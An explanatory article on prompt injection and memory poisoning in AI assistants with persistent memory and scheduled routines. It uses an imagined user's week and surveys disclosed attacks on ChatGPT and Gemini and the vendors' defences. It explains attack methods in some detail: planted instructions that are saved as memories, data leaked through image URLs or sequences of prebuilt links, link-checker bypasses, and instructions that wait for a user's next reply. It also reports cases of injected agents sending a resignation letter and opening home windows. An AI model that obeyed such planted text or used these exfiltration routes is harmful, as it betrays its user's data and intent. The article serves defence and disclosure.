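# Prompt Injection and Ambiguous Requests in AI Assistants with Memory and Routines

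## How an assistant with memory and routines works, and where outside text gets in

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. The text can be in an email, a web page, a calendar invitation or a shared file, and the user may never see it. Programmers first described the problem in 2022, when companies were starting to build products on language models. In those early products, the damage usually ended with the conversation. AI assistants have since gained persistent memory and routines. Persistent memory is a set of notes that an assistant saves in one session and loads into later ones. A routine is a saved task that an assistant runs on a schedule or after an event, without a new request from the user. Planted text can therefore enter an assistant's notes one day and affect what the assistant does weeks later, when nobody is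 watching. Vague requests add to the risk because an assistant that has to guess what its user wants may base its guess on the planted text.

### One assistant, one week

Dana, an imagined user, manages a small office and has connected an assistant to her mailbox, her calendar and a travel-booking site. On Monday she asks for a summary of her unread email. The assistant's language model has no direct access to the mailbox. It takes in text and produces text, and the amount it can take in at one time is its context window. Ordinary software around the model fills that window with the company's standing instructions, Dana's request and a list of tools, which are functions the model can call to search the mailbox, send a message or fetch a web page. The model writes a call to the mail search and stops. The software runs the search, adds the emails to the context window and starts the model again.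 *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop of reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result as the standard design for assistants that act.

On Tuesday Dana mentions that she likes the Station Hotel when she travels to Leeds, and the assistant saves a note. At seven on Wednesday morning, while she is still asleep, a routine reads her calendar and the overnight mail and posts a briefing. On Friday she types "book the usual hotel for the Leeds meeting", and the assistant checks its notes to see which hotel she means.

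On most of those days, strangers could get text to the assistant. Anyone with Dana's address could have written one of Monday's emails, and anyone could have sent an invitation that Wednesday's routine read. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI lists attachments, shared documents, forums and social media posts among the places where its browser agent may encounter hostile text, and calls the total effectively unbounded. Lan and colleagues point out that many assistants fetch a preview of any link that comes up in a conversation, so a page's title and hidden description can enter the context window without the user requesting or seeing them.

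### Instructions and data in one stream

In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the hostile text. In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text is in content the assistant reads, and the user is usually the victim.

Direct prompt injection became known first. Preamble, an AI security company, privately reported it to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). That September, Riley Goodside showed publicly that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, would abandon a translation task if the sentence to be translated contained an instruction. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection". In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), he also traced the problem to developers joining their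 own instructions and the user's text into a single string. In November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) showed in *Ignore Previous Prompt* that simple handwritten inputs were enough for both goal hijacking, which replaces the model's task, and prompt leaking, which extracts the developer's hidden instructions.

All of this assumed that the attacker typed the prompt. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) instead placed instructions invisible to human readers on web pages, and found that Microsoft's Bing Chat followed them when it read the pages for a user. They also listed other routes for such attacks, including personal assistants that process email.

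The software can't prevent prompt injection simply by labelling the email as data and telling the model to obey nothing in it. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed that with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text can never run as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs.

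In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database engine distinguishes commands from stored values. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and the company's rules, Dana's request and a stranger's email reach it as one sequence. Developers can mark the email as untrusted and train the model to give such text less weight. Both measures make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but neither makes it impossible, and David C thinks it quite possible that there will never be a complete fix.

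A public competition gives some idea of how strong the tendency is. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest favoured the attackers, who could read all of the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested. Still, some attacks succeeded against every model, and an attacker who can send email for free can try many times.

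An obvious defence is input validation, which checks text for signs of attack before the assistant reads or stores it. It works best on crude attacks. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence is in place and rewords the instruction to get past it. Subtler attacks contain no suspicious phrases. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It read like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring but directed the assistant to pass an employee's name and address to an outside site. The attack worked in half of the tests in which the user asked ChatGPT for deep research on the day's emails. In OpenAI's experience, filters usually miss such emails because detecting them amounts to detecting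 a lie, often without the necessary context.

### Writing notes and recalling them

Memory gives the same stream of text a second way to reach the model. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, set the process out in two lines. Let M be the notes the assistant already holds and U the user's input in the current session. That input has two parts, U = (q, d), where q is what the user typed and d is whatever came with it, such as a document or a web page. The writing mechanism W produces new entries, and the memory becomes

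M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

that is, the old notes together with whatever W has drawn from the current input, with the old notes in view. In a later session the user supplies a new input U′, and the assistant answers

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

R is the recall mechanism, which picks entries from the updated memory. G is the language model, which produces the answer y from the new input and the recalled entries.

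Outside text can enter memory in the first line, because W works on U and U contains d. On Monday d was Dana's inbox. Suppose one of those emails came from a rival hotel and carried text that led the assistant to record the rival as Dana's favourite. This is memory poisoning, which means causing an assistant to save a false or hostile entry in its persistent memory. By Friday the email is no longer part of the input, so a filter that scans U′ finds only Dana's harmless request, but the false note still reaches the model through R. For the attack to succeed, W must store the entry, R must select it on the day, and G must act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the odds at each step vary considerably with the model and the situation.

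In some products, the language model itself saves memories by calling a tool during the conversation. In others, a separate program called the memory manager reviews the conversation and decides what to keep. Pulipaka and colleagues see a particular difficulty with managers that work in the background, because hostile text has already entered the system by the time they run. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2024 version of ChatGPT's memory saved notes only during a chat, mostly on a clear cue such as a request to remember something. OpenAI added a background process in April 2025, and the 2026 version builds memory chiefly from that process. Depending on plan and region, it can now also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, so memories can come from a user's email as well as from conversations.

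The union sign in the first equation is a simplification because a union only adds entries. ChatGPT's background process also rewrites them, so "going to Singapore" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip. If memory is bounded, meaning that it persists but has a fixed size limit, the assistant must merge or drop old entries to make room. Merging can remove a false note, but it can also blend the note with true ones until nobody can tell where it came from.

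The systems that Pulipaka and colleagues studied recall notes in one of three ways. The simplest is to load every note into the context window. Pulipaka and colleagues give ChatGPT as the example, although OpenAI's current help page describes selection by relevance. When every note is loaded, the rival hotel's note is in the context window whether Dana asks about Leeds or about a spreadsheet.

Search by similarity is narrower. Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to an assistant, converts each note and each request into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then returns the few notes closest to the request. The false note now stays out of the spreadsheet conversation but still turns up when Dana wants a hotel, the only time it matters to the rival hotel.

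In the remaining method, a second language model reads the notes and picks those that seem useful. Pulipaka and colleagues compare this to the conversation summaries that Anthropic's Claude writes. Unlike a similarity score, a second model can use judgement, and it might reject a note that looks odd. But its job is to find relevant notes, and a false hotel preference is highly relevant to a hotel booking. The second model also reads text that a stranger may have written, so it could be exposed to prompt injection too.

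The relevance of stored information doesn't establish its provenance or authority. Provenance is the record of where the information came from, such as whether a preference came from Dana or from an email. Authority is whether the information may guide the assistant's actions or only be stored. For example, an assistant could reasonably remember that a hotel wrote to Dana offering a discount without ever choosing her hotel on that basis.

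### Two kinds of vague request

An ambiguous request omits a detail needed to carry it out, or leaves unclear how far the assistant may go. Each omission exposes the user to different risks.

When Dana says "Book the usual hotel", the request refers to a particular hotel without naming it. Filling such gaps is a large part of what memory is for. OpenAI gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy so that automatic flash will work with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT returns a general checklist; with memory, it names the diver's camera, housing and flash units and recommends a part that fits them. But relying on memory is also dangerous, because if the stored detail is false, the assistant can follow Dana's request faithfully and still book the wrong hotel, without appearing to disobey.

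"Deal with my inbox" leaves Dana's assistant to decide what to do, rather than just to fill in a missing fact, so an email that asks for a payment or a forwarded file can pass for part of the job. OpenAI advises users against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to influence the agent. Its user guide, *Understanding prompt injections*, gives the same advice. The advice is sensible, but OpenAI gives no figures for how much protection a narrower request provides, and one of its own demonstrations suggests that the protection is limited. An automated attacker, which OpenAI had built to find weaknesses in its browser agent, put a hostile email in a test inbox. The user then asked only for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across the email while doing the job and sent the user's chief executive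 a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI has since retrained the agent against attacks of this type.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a program involved in this sort of accident is called a confused deputy. It has legitimate powers, and a less privileged party misdirects it. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) had permission to write files in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write to that file, even though the user did not.

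Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two parties and no way to keep the two kinds apart. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user without a token for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler, so the mistake cannot happen.

Dana's assistant is in the compiler's position, with her mailbox and payment card in place of the billing file. Hardy's solution is hard to apply here because the compiler received the user's file name through a separate channel from its own settings, whereas the assistant has to work out what Dana wants from one run of text. Lan and colleagues describe this as a shift from asking which master the deputy was serving to asking what the master meant. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends that designers limit what a confused one can do. He endorses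 a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model handling someone's text should have no more power than that person. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not send mail or spend money.

The rule is attractive for a single conversation, but memory complicates it. On Friday the assistant is handling a request from Dana, with all of Dana's powers, and the stranger's text is now a line in its notes. Unless the note records where that text came from, the software has no basis for reducing those powers.

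### What memory adds and what routines add

Memory can make the effects of a prompt injection last beyond one conversation. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that an attack could persist between sessions by copying the injection into memory. A single exposure to a hostile page can then affect many later conversations, whereas without memory the page would have to reach the user again for each new attempt. Deleting the original conversation may not help, because deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it.

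Routines run without a user watching who might notice a problem. A user at the screen can question a strange result, but a routine may have finished hours before anyone looks. Even a user who is present can miss an attack. In one scenario from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, a user asks for urgent emails, and a planted message gets the assistant to mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary. Some routines also let outsiders control when they run. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a new Gmail message can start a task in ChatGPT, so unless the user filters by sender or subject, a stranger's email can both start the run and supply the text the assistant reads. OpenClaw, a personal assistant, has a routine called the heartbeat, which wakes it at intervals to check for anything needing attention.

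How much an unattended assistant can do depends on the product. A ChatGPT task pauses for actions that need the user's approval, which may include sending a message or changing outside data. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes routines that run without asking for approval and act through the user's linked accounts. If Dana had let her Wednesday routine book travel without her approval, the assistant could have reserved the rival hotel in her name at seven in the morning because of an email she deleted on Monday.

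## ChatGPT: instructions saved as memories, and OpenAI's fixes

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and had extended it to free and paying users by September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). By May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported to OpenAI that strangers could write to ChatGPT's memory. Other researchers have since found new ways to do this. OpenAI has mostly responded by blocking ways to send stolen data out, and has done less to prevent false memories from being saved.

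### A document, an image and a web page

In the version Rehberger tested, ChatGPT saved a memory by calling an internal tool. The software added saved memories to the model's standing instructions in later conversations. Memory was on by default. In *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger tried three ways of getting outside text to trigger the tool.

The first was a connected app. ChatGPT had just become able to open documents in Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive, and Rehberger referred it to a Google document containing instructions. ChatGPT saved each item as a separate memory and used those memories in a new conversation. An uploaded image also worked.

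Web browsing was harder to exploit. ChatGPT read Rehberger's page but did not call the memory tool. He got the tool to run a few times, unreliably, with two workarounds, one of them a delaying trick he had earlier described for Google's Gemini. This ruled out his first suspicion, that the software had a firm control such as a rule that blocks tools once outside content has entered the chat. The protection probably depended on a language model's judgement, and Rehberger found no sign of even this protection for images or connected apps. He also showed that planted text could delete all of a user's memories, or add dozens of false ones at once.

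ChatGPT saved all of this without asking the user. It displayed a "Memory updated" notice with its answer, which the user could click to see what had changed and delete it. A user who missed the notice had no other warning.

Rehberger proposed that the assistant not call tools automatically once outside content has entered the conversation, or at least let the user decide first, and that it always ask before deleting everything. This is narrower than asking for confirmation before every save, which would be tiresome, and people tend to stop reading a question they see many times a day. Under Rehberger's rule, ChatGPT could still save Dana's passing remark about the Station Hotel without asking, but it would need her approval to save a hotel preference that turned up while it was reading her email.

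OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He objected that the attack altered data in a user's profile and affected every later conversation. Security specialists usually call such unauthorized changes a loss of integrity. A loss of confidentiality, in which someone reads information without permission, tends to get more attention, and Rehberger's next report involved one.

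### From one exposure to a continuing leak

In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a second report with a working demonstration, in which ChatGPT's macOS app sent a complete copy of the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to a server of his choice (Schneier on Security, *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data*, 2024).

The leak used a weakness that Rehberger had reported in April 2023. To show an image from the web, an app requests it from the server named in the image's address, and whoever runs that server can read the whole address. If planted text gets the model to put part of a conversation into the address, the request sends that part to the server. That December, OpenAI added a check called url_safe to determine whether a link or image is safe to display. But the check ran in each app rather than on OpenAI's servers, and at first only the web version had it. The iPhone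 app stayed exposed, and the macOS and Android apps came out in 2024 with the same gap.

Until then, this kind of leak had ended with the conversation. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how memory made it last longer. The user asks ChatGPT to look at a hostile web page or document, and ChatGPT saves an instruction from it as a memory. Every new conversation then includes that instruction, so what the user types in later conversations also goes to the attacker. The image that carries the data can be invisible. Rehberger noted that an attacker could, in principle, also use the connection to send new instructions.

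OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247 of the app, and Rehberger presented the attack at a security conference on September 20. The fix stopped the app from sending conversations out through images. A website or document could still write anything into memory, and according to Embrace The Red, OpenAI had not fixed that integrity problem.

### Tenable and the second model

By 2025 OpenAI had put a separate model, SearchGPT, between ChatGPT and the web. The security company Tenable worked out how this setup operated and published its findings in *HackedGPT* on November 5, 2025. According to the report, ChatGPT has SearchGPT open web pages for it, and SearchGPT has no access to the user's memories or conversation. The design is sensible because a hostile page that takes control of SearchGPT would find nothing private to steal.

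But SearchGPT's answer becomes part of the conversation that ChatGPT reads. Tenable's researchers set up blogs, left instructions in the comments and asked ChatGPT for a summary. SearchGPT followed the instructions and included further ones in its answer, which ChatGPT then followed. A display bug could hide the extra text from the user. The researchers used the same method to get ChatGPT to save a memory that made it leak private information with every later response.

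The data also had to get past url_safe, which by this time checked most links before ChatGPT displayed them. Tenable found that url_safe always accepted addresses at bing.com, Microsoft's search engine, including the links Bing uses to forward people to other sites, and that this was enough to get private data out.

Tenable did most of this work on GPT-4o and demonstrated the memory attack only on that model. It repeated the blog-comment attack on GPT-5, which was then new. Tenable reported everything to OpenAI and helped with some of the fixes. TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* reports that OpenAI fixed some of the flaws in GPT-5 and left others open. Tenable doubted that anyone would fix prompt injection systematically in the near future. Tenable engineer Moshe Bernstein told SecurityBrief that the findings exposed a fundamental weakness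 in how language models decide what information to trust.

### Radware and the order of events

Zvika Babo of Radware, another security company, reported the next attack to OpenAI on September 26, 2025. OpenAI fixed it on December 16, and Radware (2026) announced it on January 8. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the detailed account, describes two restrictions that OpenAI had placed on memory by then. A chat that used connected apps could not also use memory, and ChatGPT would not open an attacker's links if they were stored in memory.

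The first restriction would have stopped the rival hotel's email from writing directly to Dana's notes. But Radware found that it applied in only one direction, and ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connected app. A file that the user shared could also still cause ChatGPT to create, change or delete memories.

Radware's attack combined the two. The victim shares a hostile file once, and ChatGPT saves two rules from it: to consult a particular email from the attacker before answering any message, and to store any sensitive information the user mentions. The links were in the email rather than in memory, so the second restriction didn't block them. OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a link, which was how earlier attacks had sent information out. Radware got around that with a set of ready-made links, which ChatGPT opened unaltered in an order that spelled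 out the data. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so they left no trace on the user's computer.

In another demonstration, Radware changed the medical history stored in a user's memory, and ChatGPT then gave harmful advice based on the altered history. Checking outgoing links would not have prevented this, because no data left the account.

Radware told OpenAI that an improved version of the attack worked every time, but doesn't say how many trials it ran. Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within days. Radware sells protection for AI agents and invited readers of its write-up to try it, which is a reason for some caution about its more dramatic descriptions. Rehberger, Tenable and Radware all demonstrated their attacks on accounts they controlled, and none of them describes a real victim.

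OpenAI responded by limiting which links from emails the agent may open, with an exception for well-known public ones, according to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. In January 2026, the technology site Ars Technica criticised this pattern of narrow fixes in *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, comparing them to putting up a guardrail after a small car crashes but not designing it for larger vehicles.

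### What protects ChatGPT users now

Users can read and delete their saved memories, switch memory off, or open a temporary chat that doesn't use it. Switching memory off prevents the attacks described here from lasting. Reviewing the list only helps users who do it regularly and can recognise a false entry, and a plausible entry about a hotel is harder to recognise than a strange instruction. The "Memory updated" notice is probably less useful than it was, because ChatGPT's background process can save memories after the user has left.

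The separation between memory and connected apps can't be relied on today, because only Radware describes it and, for some users, ChatGPT's memory now draws on those same apps. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) lists OpenAI's existing protections: sandboxing (running code in a closed-off environment), protections against leaks through web addresses, monitoring, and controls for company administrators. The list does not include a rule against outside text writing to memory.

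Lockdown Mode is the strictest of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI launched it for organisations on February 13, 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts on June 4. It is optional, and OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most people. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request can carry data to an attacker's server. It also turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads, and ChatGPT may not show web images. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and changes to their data where these conflict with its protections. In a company workspace, administrators decide which apps stay available, so the protection depends on their choices.

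These are fixed rules in the software, so hostile text can't override them. They would have blocked the route Rehberger used to send data out in 2024, and most likely the ones Tenable and Radware used too. But according to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting leaves memory and file uploads unchanged. A hostile file can still affect ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI does not guarantee that no data will leak. Users can also turn the setting off for a single chat, where a false memory saved under Lockdown Mode would still be present.

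OpenAI has added two milder measures. Features that connect to the network and carry unresolved risks now have an "Elevated Risk" label. OpenAI also trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, which requires the user's approval before certain consequential actions, such as making a purchase or sending some kinds of message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes tests of this policy on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The policy reduced unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data did not improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). OpenAI's examples of actions that need approval do not include saving a memory.

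### Training, and how much it has achieved

The remaining defence is in the model itself. OpenAI has built an automated attacker called GPT-Red to find injections that work, and trains its models to resist them while still completing the user's task. In OpenAI's own tests, resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. Astra resisted direct attempts to override its instructions 99.99% of the time.

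A test with the security company Gray Swan gave a less reassuring result. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. That chance was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap between the two tests comes from counting 15 attempts instead of one. An attack that fails 99.79% of the time would succeed at least once in 15 independent attempts about 3% of the time. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the attacks and tasks. The 15-attempt figure is more relevant for an assistant that reads email.

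Cheaper models may also be less resistant to prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October results for GPT-6 Sol, which matched Astra on direct attacks but failed to stop nearly 3% of the indirect ones. That is about one attack in 35, compared with one in almost 480 for Astra, if the two tests are comparable.

OpenAI released newer versions of both models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November, and the earlier scores may not apply to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found the new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its safety rules, and adjusted them in response. Jailbreaks differ from injected text, but the setback shows that robustness can decline from one version to the next.

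It is also unclear how far these scores apply to attacks on memory. The Gray Swan test covered data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised payments. Saving a false hotel preference is none of these, and it looks much more like ordinary behaviour than theft does. Researchers had to test memory separately in 2026, through ChatGPT's web interface.

### Whether the problem can be solved

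In its December 2025 post on protecting the Atlas browser, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever fully solve it. Its 2026 announcement of Lockdown Mode is slightly more hopeful. OpenAI plans to remove the "Elevated Risk" label from features once it judges that their risks are low enough for general use, which wouldn't require a complete fix. Tenable has similar doubts about a systematic fix, and David C about a complete one.

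So the disagreement is mainly about what to do in the meantime. OpenAI's emphasis on blocking the ways data can leave is easy to defend, because it fits David C's advice to limit what a confused model can do, and a rule that blocks network requests is more dependable than a model's judgement. The complaint about narrow guardrails was fair in January 2026, when each fix covered little more than the latest attack. It is less fair when applied to Lockdown Mode, which blocks whole classes of connection, although most users will never turn it on.

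Rehberger's original criticism has held up better. ChatGPT could ask the user before saving a memory that came from a stranger's document, even if prompt injection remains unsolved. This would be a fixed rule, like those in Lockdown Mode, and it would protect against false medical histories and hotel preferences as well as theft. It would also make memory less convenient and be awkward to combine with a background process that gathers memories from a user's email. OpenAI has chosen convenience, so users who want the protection have to turn memory off.

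## Gemini: hidden instructions that wait for an ordinary reply

Google's assistant, Gemini, had an early version of the rule that Rehberger proposed for ChatGPT. After reading outside text, Gemini did not use its more sensitive tools for the rest of that turn (one message from the user and the assistant's answer). Rehberger found that the rule ended too soon, because a planted instruction could wait until the next turn, when even an ordinary reply from the user would trigger it. He named the technique delayed tool invocation. Google later blocked it, but in 2025 another researcher got past the block with a "yes" from a user who did not know what it would authorise.

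### A rule that lasted one turn

In November 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard, Rehberger noticed that hostile instructions in an image could make the assistant call its tools for flights, hotels and YouTube, but not the tool that reads the user's email and documents, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*. He then tried an email with instructions to follow when the user made their next request. After retrieving the email, Gemini did not call the sensitive tool until the user asked for something else. It then searched the user's Google Drive and copied a document into the chat.

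The document did not leak, because Google had already closed the image route that might have exposed it. Rehberger reported the technique anyway and warned that it would become much more serious if Gemini gained tools that could write as well as read.

Saved memory was such a tool. Google offered it first to paying subscribers, and Rehberger subscribed for a month in autumn 2024 to test it. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published in February 2025, describes the result. A user uploads a document containing hidden instructions and asks for a summary. Gemini writes a normal summary that ends by offering to say more about the subject. When the user replies, Gemini saves false details about them. In the demonstration, these included an age of 102 and a belief that the earth is flat.

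The planted instruction appeared in the summary, so a careful reader could have spotted it. When Gemini saved the memory, it also showed a notice with a link to the user's saved information.

### What a short reply leaves out

The meaning of "yes" depends entirely on the question it answers. On its own, it is a very ambiguous request, since it specifies neither an action nor a limit. People seldom notice this because both sides of a conversation normally have the same question in mind.

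Suppose Dana uploads a brochure for a conference in Leeds, and Gemini offers to tell her more about the venue. She types "sure", thinking she has agreed to read another paragraph. But the context window also contains a stranger's instruction to change her notes depending on her reply, and the model treats "sure" as meeting the condition. The software lets the memory tool run because the new message came from the account holder with no outside text attached.

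Gemini's rule in effect checked who had sent the last message. That doesn't reliably show who chose the action, because the stranger's text stays in the context window after the turn ends. Dana's reply determined only when the action happened. In Rehberger's demonstration, even "no" would trigger the save, so a user who declined the offer would have been treated as consenting.

Rehberger recommended that Gemini ask the user to confirm any sensitive tool call once outside text has entered the conversation, as he had proposed for ChatGPT. He added that Gemini should also ask before saving any new memory.

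Google received his report in December 2024 and rated the problem as low in both likelihood and impact. The rating was partly reasonable, because the victim had to open a stranger's document, carry on the conversation and then overlook a notice. He objects on Embrace The Red that the effect on an individual could still be significant. The low likelihood also depended on how the text reached the victim, and other researchers soon found a way to deliver it that required the victim to do much less.

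### Fourteen scenarios

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, August 2025) reported attacks on Gemini's web and mobile apps and on the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. The attacker needed only the victim's email address. The attacker put hostile text in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject line of an email or the name of a shared file, and Gemini read it when the user asked about the week's events or recent mail.

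Calendar settings make some difference. Users can have Google Calendar show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once they have responded. The paper argues that most people keep the default, and that some likely attackers, such as a spouse or a boss, are known senders anyway.

Google had built some separation into Gemini. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns parts to agents for the calendar, the mailbox, home devices and so on. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent's working text stays private. But the calendar agent has to report what it finds, including event titles. Text planted in a title therefore reached the orchestrator, where it could remain until the user replied. In one demonstration, the user thanked Gemini for reading out the day's events, and Gemini opened the apartment's windows.

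Nassi and colleagues sort their 14 scenarios into five classes of threat and give each scenario a risk score.

| Class | What goes wrong | Scenarios, with risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Planted text alters one conversation | Abusive language (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Planted text changes the saved information | Disinformation (low) |
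| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Text read by one agent sets off another | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Gemini opens another app on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming the user's video over Zoom (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), stealing emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical) |

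The scores come from a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity in cars. Impact is the worst of four ratings: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, which cover the equipment, expertise, opportunity, inside knowledge and preparation time an attacker needs, and how much the victim has to do. By the paper's definitions, a typical invitation attack scores

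(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". A grid then combines likelihood with impact. Opening the windows comes out as critical because someone could photograph the user at home. The risk of burglary, which the paper treats as a safety matter, rates one step lower.

The main published result is that 73% of the threats carry a high to critical risk. Ten of the 14 scenarios do, or 71%. The published figure seems to come from counting the Zoom attack twice, once for invitations and once for email, which gives 11 of 15.

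The score for memory deserves more scrutiny because it is the lowest. The paper's text describes the harm from disinformation as minor, which would make the risk medium on the paper's own grid, but its table lists the harm as negligible and the risk as low. More importantly, the method doesn't measure how long an attack's effects last, so it scores a false memory like a single piece of false information, even though the memory could affect answers for months. The altered medical history in Radware's test of ChatGPT would fit this category, but its risk seems higher than "low".

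Memory was the only scenario for which Nassi and colleagues presented no new test, citing Rehberger's demonstration instead. Or Yair, one of the three, later disclosed in a follow-up that their technique had failed to make Gemini save a memory or schedule a recurring action, as though Google had a stricter check on those features. The evidence on Gemini's memory in early 2025 was therefore mixed, since Rehberger had succeeded with an uploaded document.

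### What Google changed

The team reported its findings on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Google's statement, which the paper prints in full, refers to "theoretical scenarios", although the attacks had worked on its live products. Google began requiring the user's approval for risky operations that involved Workspace data (such as email and files), several apps at once, or control of a device. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier, a separate model trained to recognise hostile instructions. Google then reran the original attacks with many variations, and says the defences reached all users before the paper came out.

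Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) describes how the layers fit together. Suppose Dana asks Gemini to summarise her inbox and one email is hostile. The classifier should discard that email first. If it doesn't, reminders placed around the remaining text tell the model to stick to Dana's task, and its training should also make it less likely to obey the email. Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, and it removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as unsafe. It asks Dana before taking an action such as deleting a calendar event. Nassi and colleagues note that these safeguards were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests.

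Finally, Gemini notifies the user when it has blocked something. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* explains that Gemini may then leave out the suspicious part or decline to answer. These notices can teach people what to look out for, but users won't get one for an attack that the classifier misses.

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reports in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that training reduced the attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 by about 47% on average. One adaptive attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time against the trained model alone, and 6.2% of the time once the testers added a warning to the prompt. These results strongly support using several layers of defense rather than training alone. But the tests covered only attacks that finish within a single turn, so they don't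 measure resistance to an instruction that waits for a reply. They are also old, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now lists Gemini 4 Argon, with a card updated in October 2026.

Google, like OpenAI, does not expect a complete fix. Writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes a cycle in which the company collects new attacks, generates variations on them and retrains its classifiers and models. Retraining takes time, so Google keeps the fixed rules on confirmation, links and combinations of tools in a central policy engine that staff can change quickly. It measures each improvement by simulating attacks with the defence on and off. Gavish doesn't report the resulting success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes.

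### Other ways out

Gemini's handling of links had gaps similar to those researchers found in ChatGPT. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an attack that sent the user's saved information and location to an outside site. Google had restricted images and ordinary links by then, but Gemini's own browsing tool could still open an address that contained the data. The saved information did not need to be false for this attack, because accurate information about the user was valuable to the attacker.

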